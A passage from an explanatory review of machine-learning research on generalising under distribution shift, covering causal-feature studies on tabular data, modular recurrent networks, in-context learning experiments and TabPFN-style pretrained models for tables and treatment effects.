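On Colored MNIST, the choice of validation data alone can decide which method performs best. With validation data from the training domains, a network that uses colour scores about 85% and one that uses shape scores 75%, so the engineer would set λ to 0, which gives ERM. Holding out each training domain in turn leads to the same choice, because colour predicts the label well in both. The engineer would choose shape only with validation examples from the test domain, and someone who had enough of those could train on them instead.

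In some earlier papers, researchers did not explain how they had chosen their algorithms' settings, so they may have used the test data to choose them. A new algorithm could then seem better only because its developers had tuned it differently. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that an algorithm for new domains is incomplete without a method for choosing its settings.

### Sixteen tasks with known variables

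IRM might have disappointed on images because networks can't easily find causal variables in pixels. Tabular data about people avoids this difficulty because each column already has a meaning, such as age or education. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, used 16 tasks with such data to test whether models that rely on causes perform better in a new domain.

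They sorted the columns, or features, using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. A feature counted as causal only if it almost certainly influenced the outcome and it was hard to argue that the outcome influenced it. A longer list of "arguably causal" features also included those that might be causes, or both causes and effects. For diabetes, the causal features were education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Body weight, diet and exercise were only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure and heart disease were "anti-causal", meaning effects of diabetes.

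| What the model predicts | What changes in the test | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Race | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income above $56,000 | Region of the US | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Voting in a presidential election | Region of the US | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Death in hospital | Type of insurance | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models with up to 23 methods, from decision trees to neural networks. In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the best accuracy in both the familiar and the new domain, allowing for statistical error. Models limited to the arguably causal list came next, and models limited to the strictly causal list came last. In seven tasks, models that used only the causal features mostly predicted the most common outcome.

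In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less in the new domain with all the features than with only the causal ones. A smaller drop with causal features would have supported the causal proposal even if accuracy started lower, but this clearly happened only for predicting deaths in hospital, where the model gave everyone the same prediction. Adding effects of the outcome, such as high blood pressure for diabetes, improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks that had such features.

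The special causal algorithms didn't help either. Nastl and Hardt could test them on the eight tasks with enough data from at least two training domains. IRM and four related methods, one of which Bengio had helped to develop, never beat ordinary methods using the arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt chose all settings with data from the training domains, which may have held IRM back. This doesn't affect their main result, because that compares lists of features using the same set of ordinary methods.

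Programs that search for causes automatically usually found none. One program that found some listed the number of weeks a person had worked as a cause of unemployment, though it is more plausibly an effect.

Since some of the labels could be wrong, Nastl and Hardt also tried adding or removing single features, and tested 500 random sets of features in each of 14 tasks. Using all the features was clearly worse in only one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. Leaving out the skill that the question tested, such as rounding, improved accuracy at new schools, even though the skill is one of the most obvious causes in the study. The mix of skills differed greatly between schools, which may be why a model that used the skill did worse.

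The strictly causal lists performed poorly partly because they were very short and contained too little information. Age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight, for example, are not enough to predict deaths in intensive care well. The arguably causal list gives a more informative comparison. In 15 of the 16 tasks, models using that list lost about as much accuracy in the new domain as models using all the features, so keeping only plausible causes gave almost no extra protection.

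### Do the replies rescue the causal proposal?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that these datasets do not test the theory. They looked at three of the tasks with the largest gaps between the full and causal lists, and found that the supposed causes were often the least stable features. When predicting income, for instance, the relation between income and a person's race or place of birth changed a lot between regions. Many of the features that Nastl and Hardt had not labelled causal hardly changed at all. A model with all the features could use these stable ones, so it is unsurprising that it did better.

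If a cause's relation to the outcome changes, either it was wrongly labelled a cause or something unmeasured is affecting the relation. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, attribute such changes to the second, which statisticians call hidden confounding. Suppose wealth affects both what people eat and their risk of diabetes, but nobody has recorded it. If one region is richer than another, the link between diet and diabetes will differ across the two, even if food has the same effect on the body in both. Including a column related to wealth, such as the type of health insurance, can then make predictions more stable even if that column isn't a cause of diabetes. Nastl and Hardt had noticed something similar when predicting income, where removing marital status or insurance through an employer made predictions clearly worse in the new region.

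Reddy and colleagues also compared the three kinds of feature list. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was right 69.9% of the time in new domains with the causal features, 76.7% with the arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all of them. Three of their five methods did better with the arguably causal features than with all the features, but by at most 1.2 percentage points. With all the features, IRM reached 64.9%, while an ordinary neural network reached 73.3%.

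Machlanski and colleagues generated artificial data to show that predicting only from causes can work better. In their test data, the "non-causal" features reversed their relation to the outcome. A model that used only the cause did better than one that also used these features, but it did worse when nothing reversed. However, their formula makes the outcome depend on the "non-causal" features too. The experiment therefore shows that dropping features helps when their relation to the outcome will reverse, whether or not they are causes.

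The size of the change matters too. In the smoke and coughing example with v = 10, the variance of the noise in the coughing measurement would have to rise from 1 to 12 before smoke alone gave better predictions. Nastl and Hardt similarly found in their own simulations that causal features predicted better only when the change was large and altered only the effects of the outcome. This fits Salaudeen and colleagues' argument that a benchmark has to make misleading cues stop working.

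The replies successfully defend the theory, which Nastl and Hardt had not disputed. It guarantees that a model using *all* the direct causes of an outcome will have the smallest possible worst-case error, however much the features change, as long as the way those causes produce the outcome stays the same. It doesn't guarantee the best accuracy after an ordinary change, or any benefit when the model leaves out important causes.

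As practical advice, though, the proposal becomes much narrower. The advice to use the causes becomes advice to use whatever is stable, and engineers need some way to know what that is. Machlanski and colleagues criticise Nastl and Hardt for not checking the stability of features before choosing them, but engineers can't check it in a domain they have no data from. They can compare the training domains with one another, at least in the eight tasks with enough data, but IRM does much the same thing automatically and didn't help in those tasks. Reddy and colleagues move even further from the original idea by proving that when a hidden confounder shifts, a model has to learn relationships specific to each environment as well as the invariant ones.

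### Where invariance helps

Stable relationships matter most when someone will act on the predictions, because the action can destroy the pattern the model relied on. Nastl and Hardt describe a model from the 1990s that predicted which pneumonia patients were unlikely to die, so that doctors could safely treat them at home. Patients with asthma appeared to be at low risk because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment kept them alive. A model that included asthma could score well at any hospital with the same policy, but using it to send those patients home would be dangerous.

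Nastl and Hardt's other example involves a hospital that replaced its records system in 2008. The new system changed how staff recorded measurements, and models trained on the raw entries from 2001 and 2002 became much less accurate. Models stayed surprisingly accurate if experts first grouped different recordings of the same bodily quantity together. This supports Bengio's view that the right variables make a change look small, though here people chose the variables.

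Causal constraints can also help when the relations between features change. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) gives a hypothetical example of predicting lung cancer in an observational study and then in a clinical trial. A model with causal constraints had a higher error than one without them under the original conditions, but a lower error under the new conditions.

Someone who cares most about the worst case may accept that trade. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports a causal method that beat all its rivals when each was scored on its own worst domain, though its average accuracy was only competitive. A hospital network could value that higher worst-case accuracy more than a slightly better average.

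Some newer papers also report better average results on images. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses separate branches of a network for the object in a picture and for the picture's style, and reports favourable results on DomainBed. The method also creates random new styles during training, so some of the gain may come from more varied data.

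Keeping only the features that a causal search finds in every group can make predictions much less accurate. *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (2026) describes models that predict how long patients stay in hospital. In one group of patients, a model with all the features explained 76.1% of the variation, and the same model with 21 features chosen by a causal search explained 74.5%. With only the three features that the search found in both groups, it explained 52%. In the other group, those three features explained 21%.

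## Modular networks with limited communication

IRM changes what a network minimises in training but not its design. Bengio's proposal would also change the design, by dividing the network into modules that exchange little information. On small artificial tasks, modular networks have often performed better than standard ones when conditions changed, but it's less clear that the modules are the reason.

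### A small state inside a large one

Bengio (2017), in *The Consciousness Prior*, described a network with two internal states. One, h, is a long list of numbers that summarises everything the network has recently taken in. The other, c, is a very short list. At each time step, an attention mechanism forms a new c by picking a handful of elements from h. The selection depends on the previous c and random noise. The network then uses c to make a prediction or choose an action. Bengio compared h to the contents of almost the whole brain and c to a single thought. By "consciousness" he meant only the ability to focus on information and report it, and "prior" is another word for an inductive bias.

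Bengio's example is a pile of blocks that may fall off a table. Nobody can predict where every block will land, so a network that tries to predict the pixels will do badly. Predicting the single fact of whether the pile will fall is much easier. He hoped that training a network to make such predictions from a few elements would push it to represent the world in useful concepts.

Bengio's 2017 paper contains no experiments and leaves open how to train the attention. If the network is trained only to predict accurately, it can succeed by attending to things that are trivially predictable and useless.

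### The dropped ball

In December 2019 Bengio revised the paper and stated the assumption about the world behind this design, which is that high-level variables form a sparse factor graph. A factor graph writes a joint probability as a product,

P(V₁, …, Vₘ) = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ / Z,

where each factor f scores how well the values of some of the variables fit together, and Z scales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. The graph is sparse if each factor involves only a few variables.

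Bengio illustrated this in his keynote with the sentence "if I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground". It is a strong prediction that involves only a person, a ball and the ground, and it doesn't depend on the colour of the walls or anything else in the room. Using factors with few variables can make a model much smaller. A table covering every combination of 20 yes-or-no variables has 1,048,576 entries, while 30 factors with three variables each need only 240 entries in total. If the small-change hypothesis also holds, a learner would have to revise only a few of those factors after a shift.

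Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, point out that pixels don't work this way, since you can rarely predict much about a fourth pixel from three others. They also distinguish their assumption from the common one that high-level variables are independent. For example, a ball and the hand holding it are closely related, as are tables and chairs. Unlike the causal graphs in earlier sections, a factor graph allows two variables to cause each other, as voltage and current can.

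Goyal and Bengio's main evidence for sparsity is that people can say useful things in short sentences. This is suggestive, but short sentences work partly because the listener fills in the rest. Someone told that a dropped ball will fall to the ground, for example, assumes that it isn't full of helium and that nobody will catch it. Goyal and Bengio themselves describe words as mostly pointers to intuitive knowledge that people can't put into words, and that knowledge may not be sparse.

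### One time step

Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, built a network on these ideas, with Bengio as a co-author. They started from the LSTM, a standard recurrent network, which carries a state forward from each step to the next. An LSTM connects all its units to one another. To keep six processes separate, it would have to learn to set five sixths of those connections to exactly zero. Goyal and colleagues instead split the network into modules, called recurrent independent mechanisms (RIMs), each a small LSTM with its own weights and state. At each time step:

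1. Each module computes a query from its state, which is a list of numbers describing what it is looking for. The program compares the query with the current input to get a score, s. A blank input always scores 0, so the module gives the real input a share eˢ/(eˢ + 1) of its attention and the blank gets the rest.
2. The program activates a fixed number of modules, the ones that give the real input the most attention. If three modules score 2, 0.5 and −1, their shares are 0.88, 0.62 and 0.27. With room for two, the third stays inactive.
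3. Each active module updates its state from what it has read, using its own weights. The inactive modules keep their states unchanged.
4. Each active module then uses attention to read from the states of all the modules, and adds the result to its own state. It can read from inactive modules too, because they may hold something from earlier that matters now.

Two bouncing balls show why modules with limited communication might help. The balls move independently except when they collide, so ideally a different module would follow each ball, and the modules would need to communicate only at collisions. The network has to learn this division of roles during training.

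### Longer gaps, extra balls and Atari games

Goyal and colleagues tested RIMs in conditions that differed from training:

| Task | What changed | RIMs | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating ten digits after a gap (loss, lower is better) | Gap of 200 steps instead of 50 | 0.00 | 3.56 | 0.54 |
| Recognising a digit from its pixels, one at a time | Images of 19 × 19 pixels instead of 14 × 14 | 73.4% | 52.2% | 51.6% |
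| Making a simulated robot run (reward) | Disturbed joints | 3,800 | 2,500 | – |
| Translating English into German (score out of 100) | Transcribed talks instead of news and parliamentary text | 23.7 | 21.3 | 22.9 |

On the copying task, all three networks performed perfectly with the gap they had trained on. The robot controllers also performed about equally well before the disturbance, with rewards of 5,300 for RIMs and 5,400 for the LSTM. These results match Bengio's proposal, which predicts that modular networks will perform about as well as others in familiar conditions and decline less in new ones.

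But further tests make it less clear that the improvements came from the modules. On the copying task, a network with only one module had a loss of 0.2 with the longer gap, so most of the improvement over the LSTM didn't require several modules. Goyal and colleagues note that a single module still differs from an LSTM because it can use attention to read its own state. Results could also depend heavily on how many modules were active. On the larger digit images, accuracy was 73.4% with four of the six modules active but 43.1% with five, which is worse than the LSTM. The clearest evidence for keeping some modules inactive comes from the robot test, where the reward after the disturbance fell from 3,800 to 2,700 when all six were active.

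In the bouncing-ball experiments, Goyal and colleagues trained networks on videos of four balls and tested them on six to eight, then did the reverse. Each network received 15 frames and predicted the next 35. RIMs predicted the motion more accurately than the LSTM in both cases, and doubling the LSTM from 256 units to 512 barely changed the gap. When each module received its own strip of the picture, the active modules matched the positions of the balls early in training, but less so later. The researchers suggest that a network that can predict a ball's path no longer needs to attend to it constantly.

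They also replaced the LSTM with RIMs in a program that learns to play Atari video games, without changing any other setting. Of the 41 games for which they list scores, RIMs had the higher average in 35, the LSTM in 5, and one was a tie. In Demon Attack the score rose from about 26,000 to 230,000, while in Kangaroo it fell from 13,000 to 1,800. Each average comes from only three runs. The programs were playing the games they had trained on, so these scores are mainly evidence that RIMs learn well. In a preliminary test of transfer, training on three games helped RIMs on 9 of 12 others and the LSTM on 3.

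*Fast and Slow Learning of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2021) combines this design with meta-learning. An inner loop quickly updates the active modules, while an outer loop slowly adjusts the attention that selects and connects them.

### A shared workspace

In the 2019 design, any active module can read from any other. Goyal and Bengio wanted a tighter bottleneck, inspired by global workspace theory. In this neuroscience theory, specialised parts of the brain compete to put information into a small shared memory, which broadcasts it to all of them. Goyal and Bengio expected the bottleneck to force the modules to use a common code. For example, a module that plans an escape could receive the same message, "there is a fire", from either smell or sight. One source could then replace another in a combination that had not occurred in training.

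Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, added a shared workspace with a few slots to both RIMs and transformers. At each step, the modules compete by attention to write to the slots, and then every module reads from them. This also reduces computation, which grows in proportion to the number of modules instead of its square.

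The best evidence for the bottleneck comes from a bouncing-ball task in which the researchers varied the bottleneck's size. They measured how well the network kept different balls in different modules, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is about chance. A network whose modules communicated in pairs scored 0.28. Networks with a workspace scored 0.15 with two slots, 0.92 with five and 0.35 with ten. Limiting communication can therefore help a lot, but the limit has to be tuned. This fits Bahdanau and colleagues' finding that modules recombined better when they passed on less information.

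Other gains were small. In a test of finding a hidden object at the end of a video, a transformer with a workspace was right 71.3% of the time and an ordinary one 70.8%, a difference about as large as the uncertainty in the figures. Most of these tests used the same kind of data in training and testing, so they provide little evidence about distribution shift. In the main exception, RIMs trained on one Atari game and then another, and adding a workspace typically improved their scores by 11% to 13%.

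### Do modules find the right roles?

If a modular network does well, its modules may have specialised as intended, or the design may simply be easier to train. On real data it's hard to tell, because nobody knows what the right division of labour is. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, therefore made data with a known answer. In the simplest version, each example has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c that says which rule applies. The correct output is

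y = a₍c₎x₁ + b₍c₎x₂,

where each rule has its own a and b. There were between 2 and 32 rules, and each modular network had exactly as many modules as there were rules, so ideally each module would learn one rule. They compared four kinds of network:

- **Monolithic:** a single network receives everything.
- **Modular:** each module gives an answer and a confidence, and the output is the average of the answers weighted by confidence.
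- **Modular, choosing by label:** the same, except that the weights depend only on c, so x₁ and x₂ can't distract the network when it chooses a module.
- **Perfectly specialised:** the researchers assign one module to each rule.

They trained about 20,000 models and tested them on data like the training data and on data with more widely spread numbers or longer sequences. The perfectly specialised networks did best in most comparisons, and their advantage was largest when there were many rules. Ordinary modular networks generally beat monolithic ones, but often only slightly. With few rules, the monolithic networks did about as well and sometimes better.

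The modular networks did not find the right specialisation by themselves. Some modules were hardly ever active while others handled several rules, a problem called collapse. Both collapse and poor specialisation got worse as the number of rules grew. Letting the networks choose modules by the label alone helped only slightly, even though the label was all they needed to choose correctly.

Mittal and colleagues concluded that modular networks need further inductive biases, such as a penalty for using modules unevenly. They used the same generic training settings throughout, so careful tuning might have improved the results. They also gave every network unlimited data, which may have hidden some of the benefit of modules. Goyal and Bengio describe an inductive bias as "training data in disguise" and expect its advantage to be smaller on very large datasets.

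This result supports half of Bengio's proposal. The right modular structure does improve performance when conditions change, but ordinary training doesn't reliably produce it, even in a problem as simple as choosing between 32 formulas. Bahdanau and colleagues had the same trouble when their networks had to learn how to connect their modules.

### Experts in language models

Many current language models contain something like modules. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small router network sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many sub-networks called experts. Developers use these layers mainly for efficiency, because a model can store far more weights than it uses on any one token.

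Experts resemble RIMs in that only some are active at a time. But an expert has no state to preserve while it's inactive, and it doesn't select what to read from the other experts. The layer combines the active experts' outputs. Information also flows freely between tokens in the rest of the transformer, so there is no narrow workspace.

Researchers disagree about what the experts specialise in. According to *RouterInterp* (2026), a 2024 analysis of the model Mixtral found that its routing followed syntax more closely than topic. *RouterInterp* also describes a competing view, that one expert may cover a scattered set of very narrow topics. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports finding experts with precise tasks. In its examples, these tasks tend to progress from word forms in early layers to grammar, then subject knowledge and finally formatting. The amount of specialisation depends on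 the model. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) found that 56.2% of the experts in a Qwen model preferred either Hebrew or English, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model. The expert may not be the right unit to study, and *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) looks for specialisation in the individual neurons inside each expert.

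*EMO* (2026) comes closest to testing Bengio's idea in a language model. During pretraining, all the tokens in a document have to share one pool of experts, which encourages experts that are useful for the same subject to group together without subject labels. The resulting groups matched areas of meaning instead of surface patterns in the text, and the model still worked well with only a small fraction of its experts. So a large network can develop meaningful modules if its training encourages them. These modules make the model easier to deploy and adapt, but the full model only matched standard mixture-of-experts models in general performance, and the results don't show that it copes better with unfamiliar conditions.

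No modular design of this family appears to have shown such an advantage at the scale of a current language model, but there seems to be no published test of RIMs or a shared workspace at that size. Attention is the part of Bengio's proposal that has clearly scaled, and transformers use it without separate modules or a bottleneck. Goyal and Bengio wrote that larger datasets and more computing power were "important but insufficient" without additional inductive biases, though they allowed that scaling up networks might help close the gap with human thought.

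## Learning a new task from the prompt

Meta-learning, another part of Bengio's proposal, now occurs at the scale of current language models, though not in the way he had planned. He wanted an outer loop that would train networks to recover quickly from changes in distribution. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict the next token of text, but the model could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt.

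### Web text as an outer loop

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, described this as meta-learning. Pretraining is the outer loop, which sets the weights. Reading the prompt is the inner loop, which leaves the weights as they are. They called the inner loop in-context learning. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, give a short example:

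maison → house, chat → cat, chien →

The model continues with "dog", although the prompt never mentions translation. Pretraining can produce this ability because many documents contain small repeated tasks, such as vocabulary lists. A network that works out the pattern from the first few lines will predict the rest better.

Brown and colleagues usually gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples, so this is what Bengio called k-shot generalisation. Larger models tended to benefit more from the examples. Brown and colleagues also considered distribution shift. They worried that further training a large model on one narrow dataset would teach it correlations that hold only in that dataset. A handful of examples in a prompt gives the model less opportunity to learn these correlations.

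"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" leaves open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it learned in training. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction and 71.2% with examples in the prompt. The examples couldn't have taught it the answers to other questions, so they probably helped it recognise what kind of answer to give.

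### Fitting functions from examples

Garg and colleagues investigated this by training small transformers from scratch on tasks they controlled completely. Each prompt has a hidden rule, which multiplies every number in the input by a secret multiplier and adds up the results. With two numbers per input, a prompt might be

(1, 0) → 3, (0, 1) → −2, (2, 1) →

The multipliers must be 3 and −2, so the answer is 2 × 3 − 1 × 2 = 4. The actual inputs had 20 numbers each, and every training prompt used new random multipliers. The network learned to predict each output from the examples before it.

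The researchers then froze the weights and tested the network on new multipliers. On a scale where always answering 0 gives an error of 1, its error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. The best possible method, least squares, is exact after 20. The network must have learned a general procedure for fitting linear functions, because memorisation can't explain errors this low. It had trained on 32 million sets of multipliers, and even the closest would have given an error of about 0.2.

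This procedure also worked on prompts somewhat unlike those in training, for example when the outputs contained noise or the final input came from a different region than the examples. Larger networks often performed much better on such prompts. *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023) reports that GPT-3, although trained on text, could also fit linear functions from examples in its prompt, and did so as well as a standard statistical method.

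### How many tasks are enough?

The network in the main experiment trained on new multipliers every time, whereas real training data contains a limited number of tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied that number, M, by using only M different sets of multipliers in the training data. Each prompt had up to 16 noisy examples with 8 numbers each. They compared the transformer with two ideal strategies.

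The first strategy assumes that the task is one of the M from training. It weights each set of multipliers wᵢ in proportion to

exp( −Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ² ),

where xⱼ and yⱼ are the examples in the prompt, wᵢ·xⱼ is the output that wᵢ predicts, and σ² is the variance of the noise. It then averages the M sets using these weights. This gives the lowest possible training loss but works badly on new tasks. The second strategy, ridge regression, considers every possible set of multipliers. It is the best strategy for new tasks, which Raventós and colleagues drew at random from all possible multipliers.

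With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first strategy and couldn't solve new tasks well. As the number of tasks increased, it gradually began to behave like ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more examples of the same tasks made the transformer more like the first strategy and worse at new tasks. Above the threshold, the extra examples improved its performance on new tasks, even though the first strategy would still have given a lower training loss. So the transformer or its training must have an inductive bias towards the general solution.

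The threshold rose only moderately for harder problems, from roughly 16,000 tasks for inputs of 8 numbers to 33,000 for 16 and 66,000 for 32, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. Making a small transformer larger also raised the threshold, perhaps because a larger network can memorise more tasks.

These results fit Fang and colleagues' finding that variety in CLIP's training data mattered more than the amount. They also show that a network can go well beyond the particular tasks it trained on. But the new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks, as with Lake and Baroni's made-up languages, so the i.i.d. assumption still held for whole tasks. In the terms of *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a problem can be new in the inner loop but still come from the distribution of tasks used in the outer loop.

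### Functions outside the training mixture

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) tested a transformer on kinds of function that were missing from its training. They trained it on prompts that each contained examples of either a straight line or a wave. Given new examples of either kind, it identified the kind and predicted well.

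They then gave the transformer examples of a weighted sum of a line and a wave. Someone who understood both might guess that the two had been added, but the transformer's predictions were reasonable only when either the line or the wave contributed most of the sum. When both contributed substantially, its predictions were erratic and didn't even fit the examples in the prompt.

The transformer also failed on extreme versions of a type of function it had seen in training. The waves in training averaged one cycle per unit of distance, and only about 100 in a billion had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The transformer handled fairly rare frequencies well but broke down as they became practically absent from training. Yadlowsky and colleagues concluded that in-context learning may depend more on what the training mixture covers than on any general ability to extrapolate.

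This is close to Bengio's complaint, but it concerns new tasks rather than new examples. The largest of these transformers had only 9.5 million weights, though, and the researchers varied size only when testing how well a network chose between familiar kinds of function. Their results therefore can't show whether a much larger model would learn to combine a line and a wave. It is also unclear what would correspond to such a sum in ordinary language, where nobody can list the tasks in the training data.

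### Millions of made-up causal models

If coverage is what matters, developers can try to cover as many tasks as possible. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *TabPFN*, did this for tables of data, in which each row might be a patient and each column a measurement. They used structural causal models to generate the tasks, which makes TabPFN the clearest case of meta-learning and causal assumptions working together. Training went as follows:

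1. A program draws a random causal graph, with a preference for simple ones. It gives each variable a random rule for computing its value from its direct causes and some noise.
2. It picks some variables as the columns of a table and another as the one to predict. The rest stay hidden. The variable to predict may be a cause of the columns, an effect of them, or both.
3. It draws fresh noise for each row and works through the graph to fill in the table. It then cuts the range of the variable to predict into intervals, so that the task is to choose a class.
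4. The transformer receives the whole table with some of the classes missing, and training adjusts its weights to give the missing classes a higher probability.
5. The program discards the table and starts again with a new causal model.

Half of the tables came from random neural networks instead of causal graphs. The transformer trained on about 9 million tables in 20 hours on eight graphics processors, and its weights never changed after that. A user enters the labelled rows of a real table together with the rows to classify, and the transformer returns probabilities for all the rows to be classified in a single pass, usually in under a second.

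In theory, this training teaches the network to average over every causal model that could have produced the table:

P(y | x, table) = Σ P(y | x, model) × P(model | table).

Suppose there are only two possible causal models, both equally likely at first, and the observed table is three times as probable under the first as under the second. The first then gets a weight of 0.75 and the second 0.25. If the first predicts disease with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.5, the answer is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8. The network learns to go straight from the table to an approximate answer, without explicitly listing the causal models or calculating their weights.

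TabPFN doesn't need to find the right causal graph to predict further rows from the same source. If a model in which rain causes umbrella use and one in which umbrella use causes rain fit a table equally well, they also make the same predictions for those rows. Hollmann and colleagues say that TabPFN does no causal inference. They place it on "rung 1.5" of a ladder where the first rung is association and the second is predicting the effects of interventions.

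TabPFN's causal structure is in the program that generates its training data. The network is a fairly ordinary transformer, with no separate modules, narrow workspace or place to store a causal graph. So TabPFN supports Bengio's ideas about meta-learning across many tasks and about causal models as a useful description of the world, but not his ideas about network design.

It also leaves out the change in distribution that Bengio wanted the outer loop to use. The causal model changes between tables, but all the rows within a table come from the same model. The original training therefore never required the network to classify rows from a different distribution than the labelled ones. Altering one mechanism between the labelled and unlabelled rows would be closer to his proposal.

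### TabPFN on real tables

The original TabPFN handled tables with up to 1,000 labelled rows. On 18 such datasets it clearly beat boosted decision trees, long the usual choice for tables, and performed about as well as automated systems that spent an hour choosing and tuning a model.

A second version of TabPFN, with about 7 million weights, appeared in *Nature* in 2025. It was trained on about 130 million made-up tables, according to *TabPFN*, a guide for statisticians by Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025). On more than 50 datasets with up to 10,000 rows, it significantly outperformed random forests and three leading kinds of boosted trees, and its developers said it beat all previous methods "by a wide margin".

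Zhang and colleagues tested this version under covariate shift, a change in the inputs alone. In their simulations, five sixths of the training inputs came from the lower half of a range and five sixths of the test inputs from the upper half. Without any adjustment, TabPFN beat a method designed for covariate shift on four of five functions. On two real datasets, on aerofoil noise and concrete strength, its error was between about 27% and 71% of the next-best method's. These results are impressive, but covariate shift is a mild test when the training data still includes some examples from the whole range.

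*Beyond IID* (2026) compares three pretrained models for tables, including a later TabPFN, with eight conventional methods on 142 datasets. Some of the tests use groups absent from the labelled rows, such as a new hospital or country, and others use later dates. The pretrained models did best on small datasets and on ordinary random splits. They stayed competitive on later dates when there were up to 100,000 training rows, but lost to conventional methods on new groups. Some of the researchers work for the company that develops TabPFN, so they had no obvious reason to understate its performance.

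Prior Labs has since narrowed the gap. Its *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a model with 220 million weights, about four times as many as its predecessor. The model ranks first overall on the same benchmark, but carefully tuned conventional neural networks still do better on new groups, later dates and large tables. On tables with up to 100,000 rows, it matches the best conventional methods on new groups and later dates.

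This is some evidence that larger models cope better with shifts, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size, because Prior Labs also changed how the network processes numbers and included more grouped data in the made-up training tables. In some tests on new groups, TabPFN was given a label for each row's group, which is the kind of information Bottou wanted engineers to keep. Another model, *OrionMoE-v1.0* (2026), still ranks lower on new groups and later dates than on ordinary splits.

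### Does the causal part matter?

TabPFN's success might owe more to the number of its training tasks than to the causal models that generated them. In *Generalization Can Emerge in Tabular Foundation Models From a Single Table*, Ma, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) trained a similar transformer without causal models, using one real table that described colleges in 7,063 rows and 45 columns. They made many tasks from it by repeatedly choosing one column to predict and a random selection of the others to predict it from.

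This network nearly matched a random forest with default settings on 107 other datasets, most of which had nothing to do with colleges. Ma and colleagues also trained a network on the pixels of handwritten digits, and it could predict house prices in California. Across 88 training tables, training on a table from the same field as the test data gave no advantage. The number of columns mattered far more than the number of rows, because more columns allow more tasks. When the researchers increased only the number of tasks, from five to tens of thousands, the networks improved from barely better than chance to good.

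As with the linear functions, then, much of the ability to learn new tasks comes from training on a large number of them. However, TabPFN meets a higher standard than a random forest with default settings, and the columns of a real table are themselves products of cause and effect. Hollmann and colleagues also compared their mixture of causal graphs and random neural networks with the random neural networks alone, and took the result as support for the causal graphs. Causal models are therefore probably a good way to generate varied, realistic tasks, but not essential.

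### Estimating the effects of treatments

Predicting an outcome is different from predicting how a treatment would change it. Researchers have used TabPFN for the second task, as part of a standard statistical procedure for estimating the average treatment effect. This effect is the difference between the average outcome if everyone received the treatment and the average outcome if nobody did. TabPFN predicts each person's chance of receiving the treatment and their outcome with and without it, and a formula combines these predictions into the estimate.

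*Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues, 2026) tried this on simulated data with a known true effect. In a simple case, the estimates were off by 1–2% on average with TabPFN and similar pretrained models, and by 0.3% with a regression of exactly the right form. In a complex case, the error was under 10% with the pretrained models and about 15% with the best conventional alternative. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 90–91% of the time with the pretrained models and 66% with that alternative.

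These figures rely on cross-fitting, which means predicting for each person using only other people's data. Without it, in the simple case with 200 people, TabPFN's intervals contained the true effect only 66% of the time. The network seemed to be partly copying the treatments in its input.

In this procedure, people still supply the causal assumptions. Causal foundation models instead build them into the training (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026, *Causal Foundation Models*). A program again draws a random causal model and generates a table from it. It then intervenes on the causal model by setting the treatment to a chosen value for each new case, regardless of what would normally determine it, and works out the outcomes. The network has to predict these outcomes from the original table alone. This is closer to Bengio's proposal than TabPFN is, since the outer loop now trains the network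 to predict what happens after a change.

Stith and colleagues, who also develop such models, compared the first three with conventional methods on an existing benchmark based on a study of job training. The benchmark uses simulated outcomes, so researchers can know the true effects. The table shows errors in the average effect, as a fraction of its true size, for two comparison groups:

| Method | Error, first group | Error, second group | Typical time |
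|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 0.17 | 0.24 | 18 seconds |
| Do-PFN | 0.88 | 0.89 | 2 minutes |
| CausalFM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 31 seconds |
| Separate tuned models for treated and untreated people | 0.28 | 0.04 | 30 minutes |
| Reweighting people by their chance of treatment | 0.15 | 0.08 | – |

CausalPFN was competitive with the best conventional methods and about 100 times faster than the tuned models. The other two pretrained models predicted effects much too close to zero.

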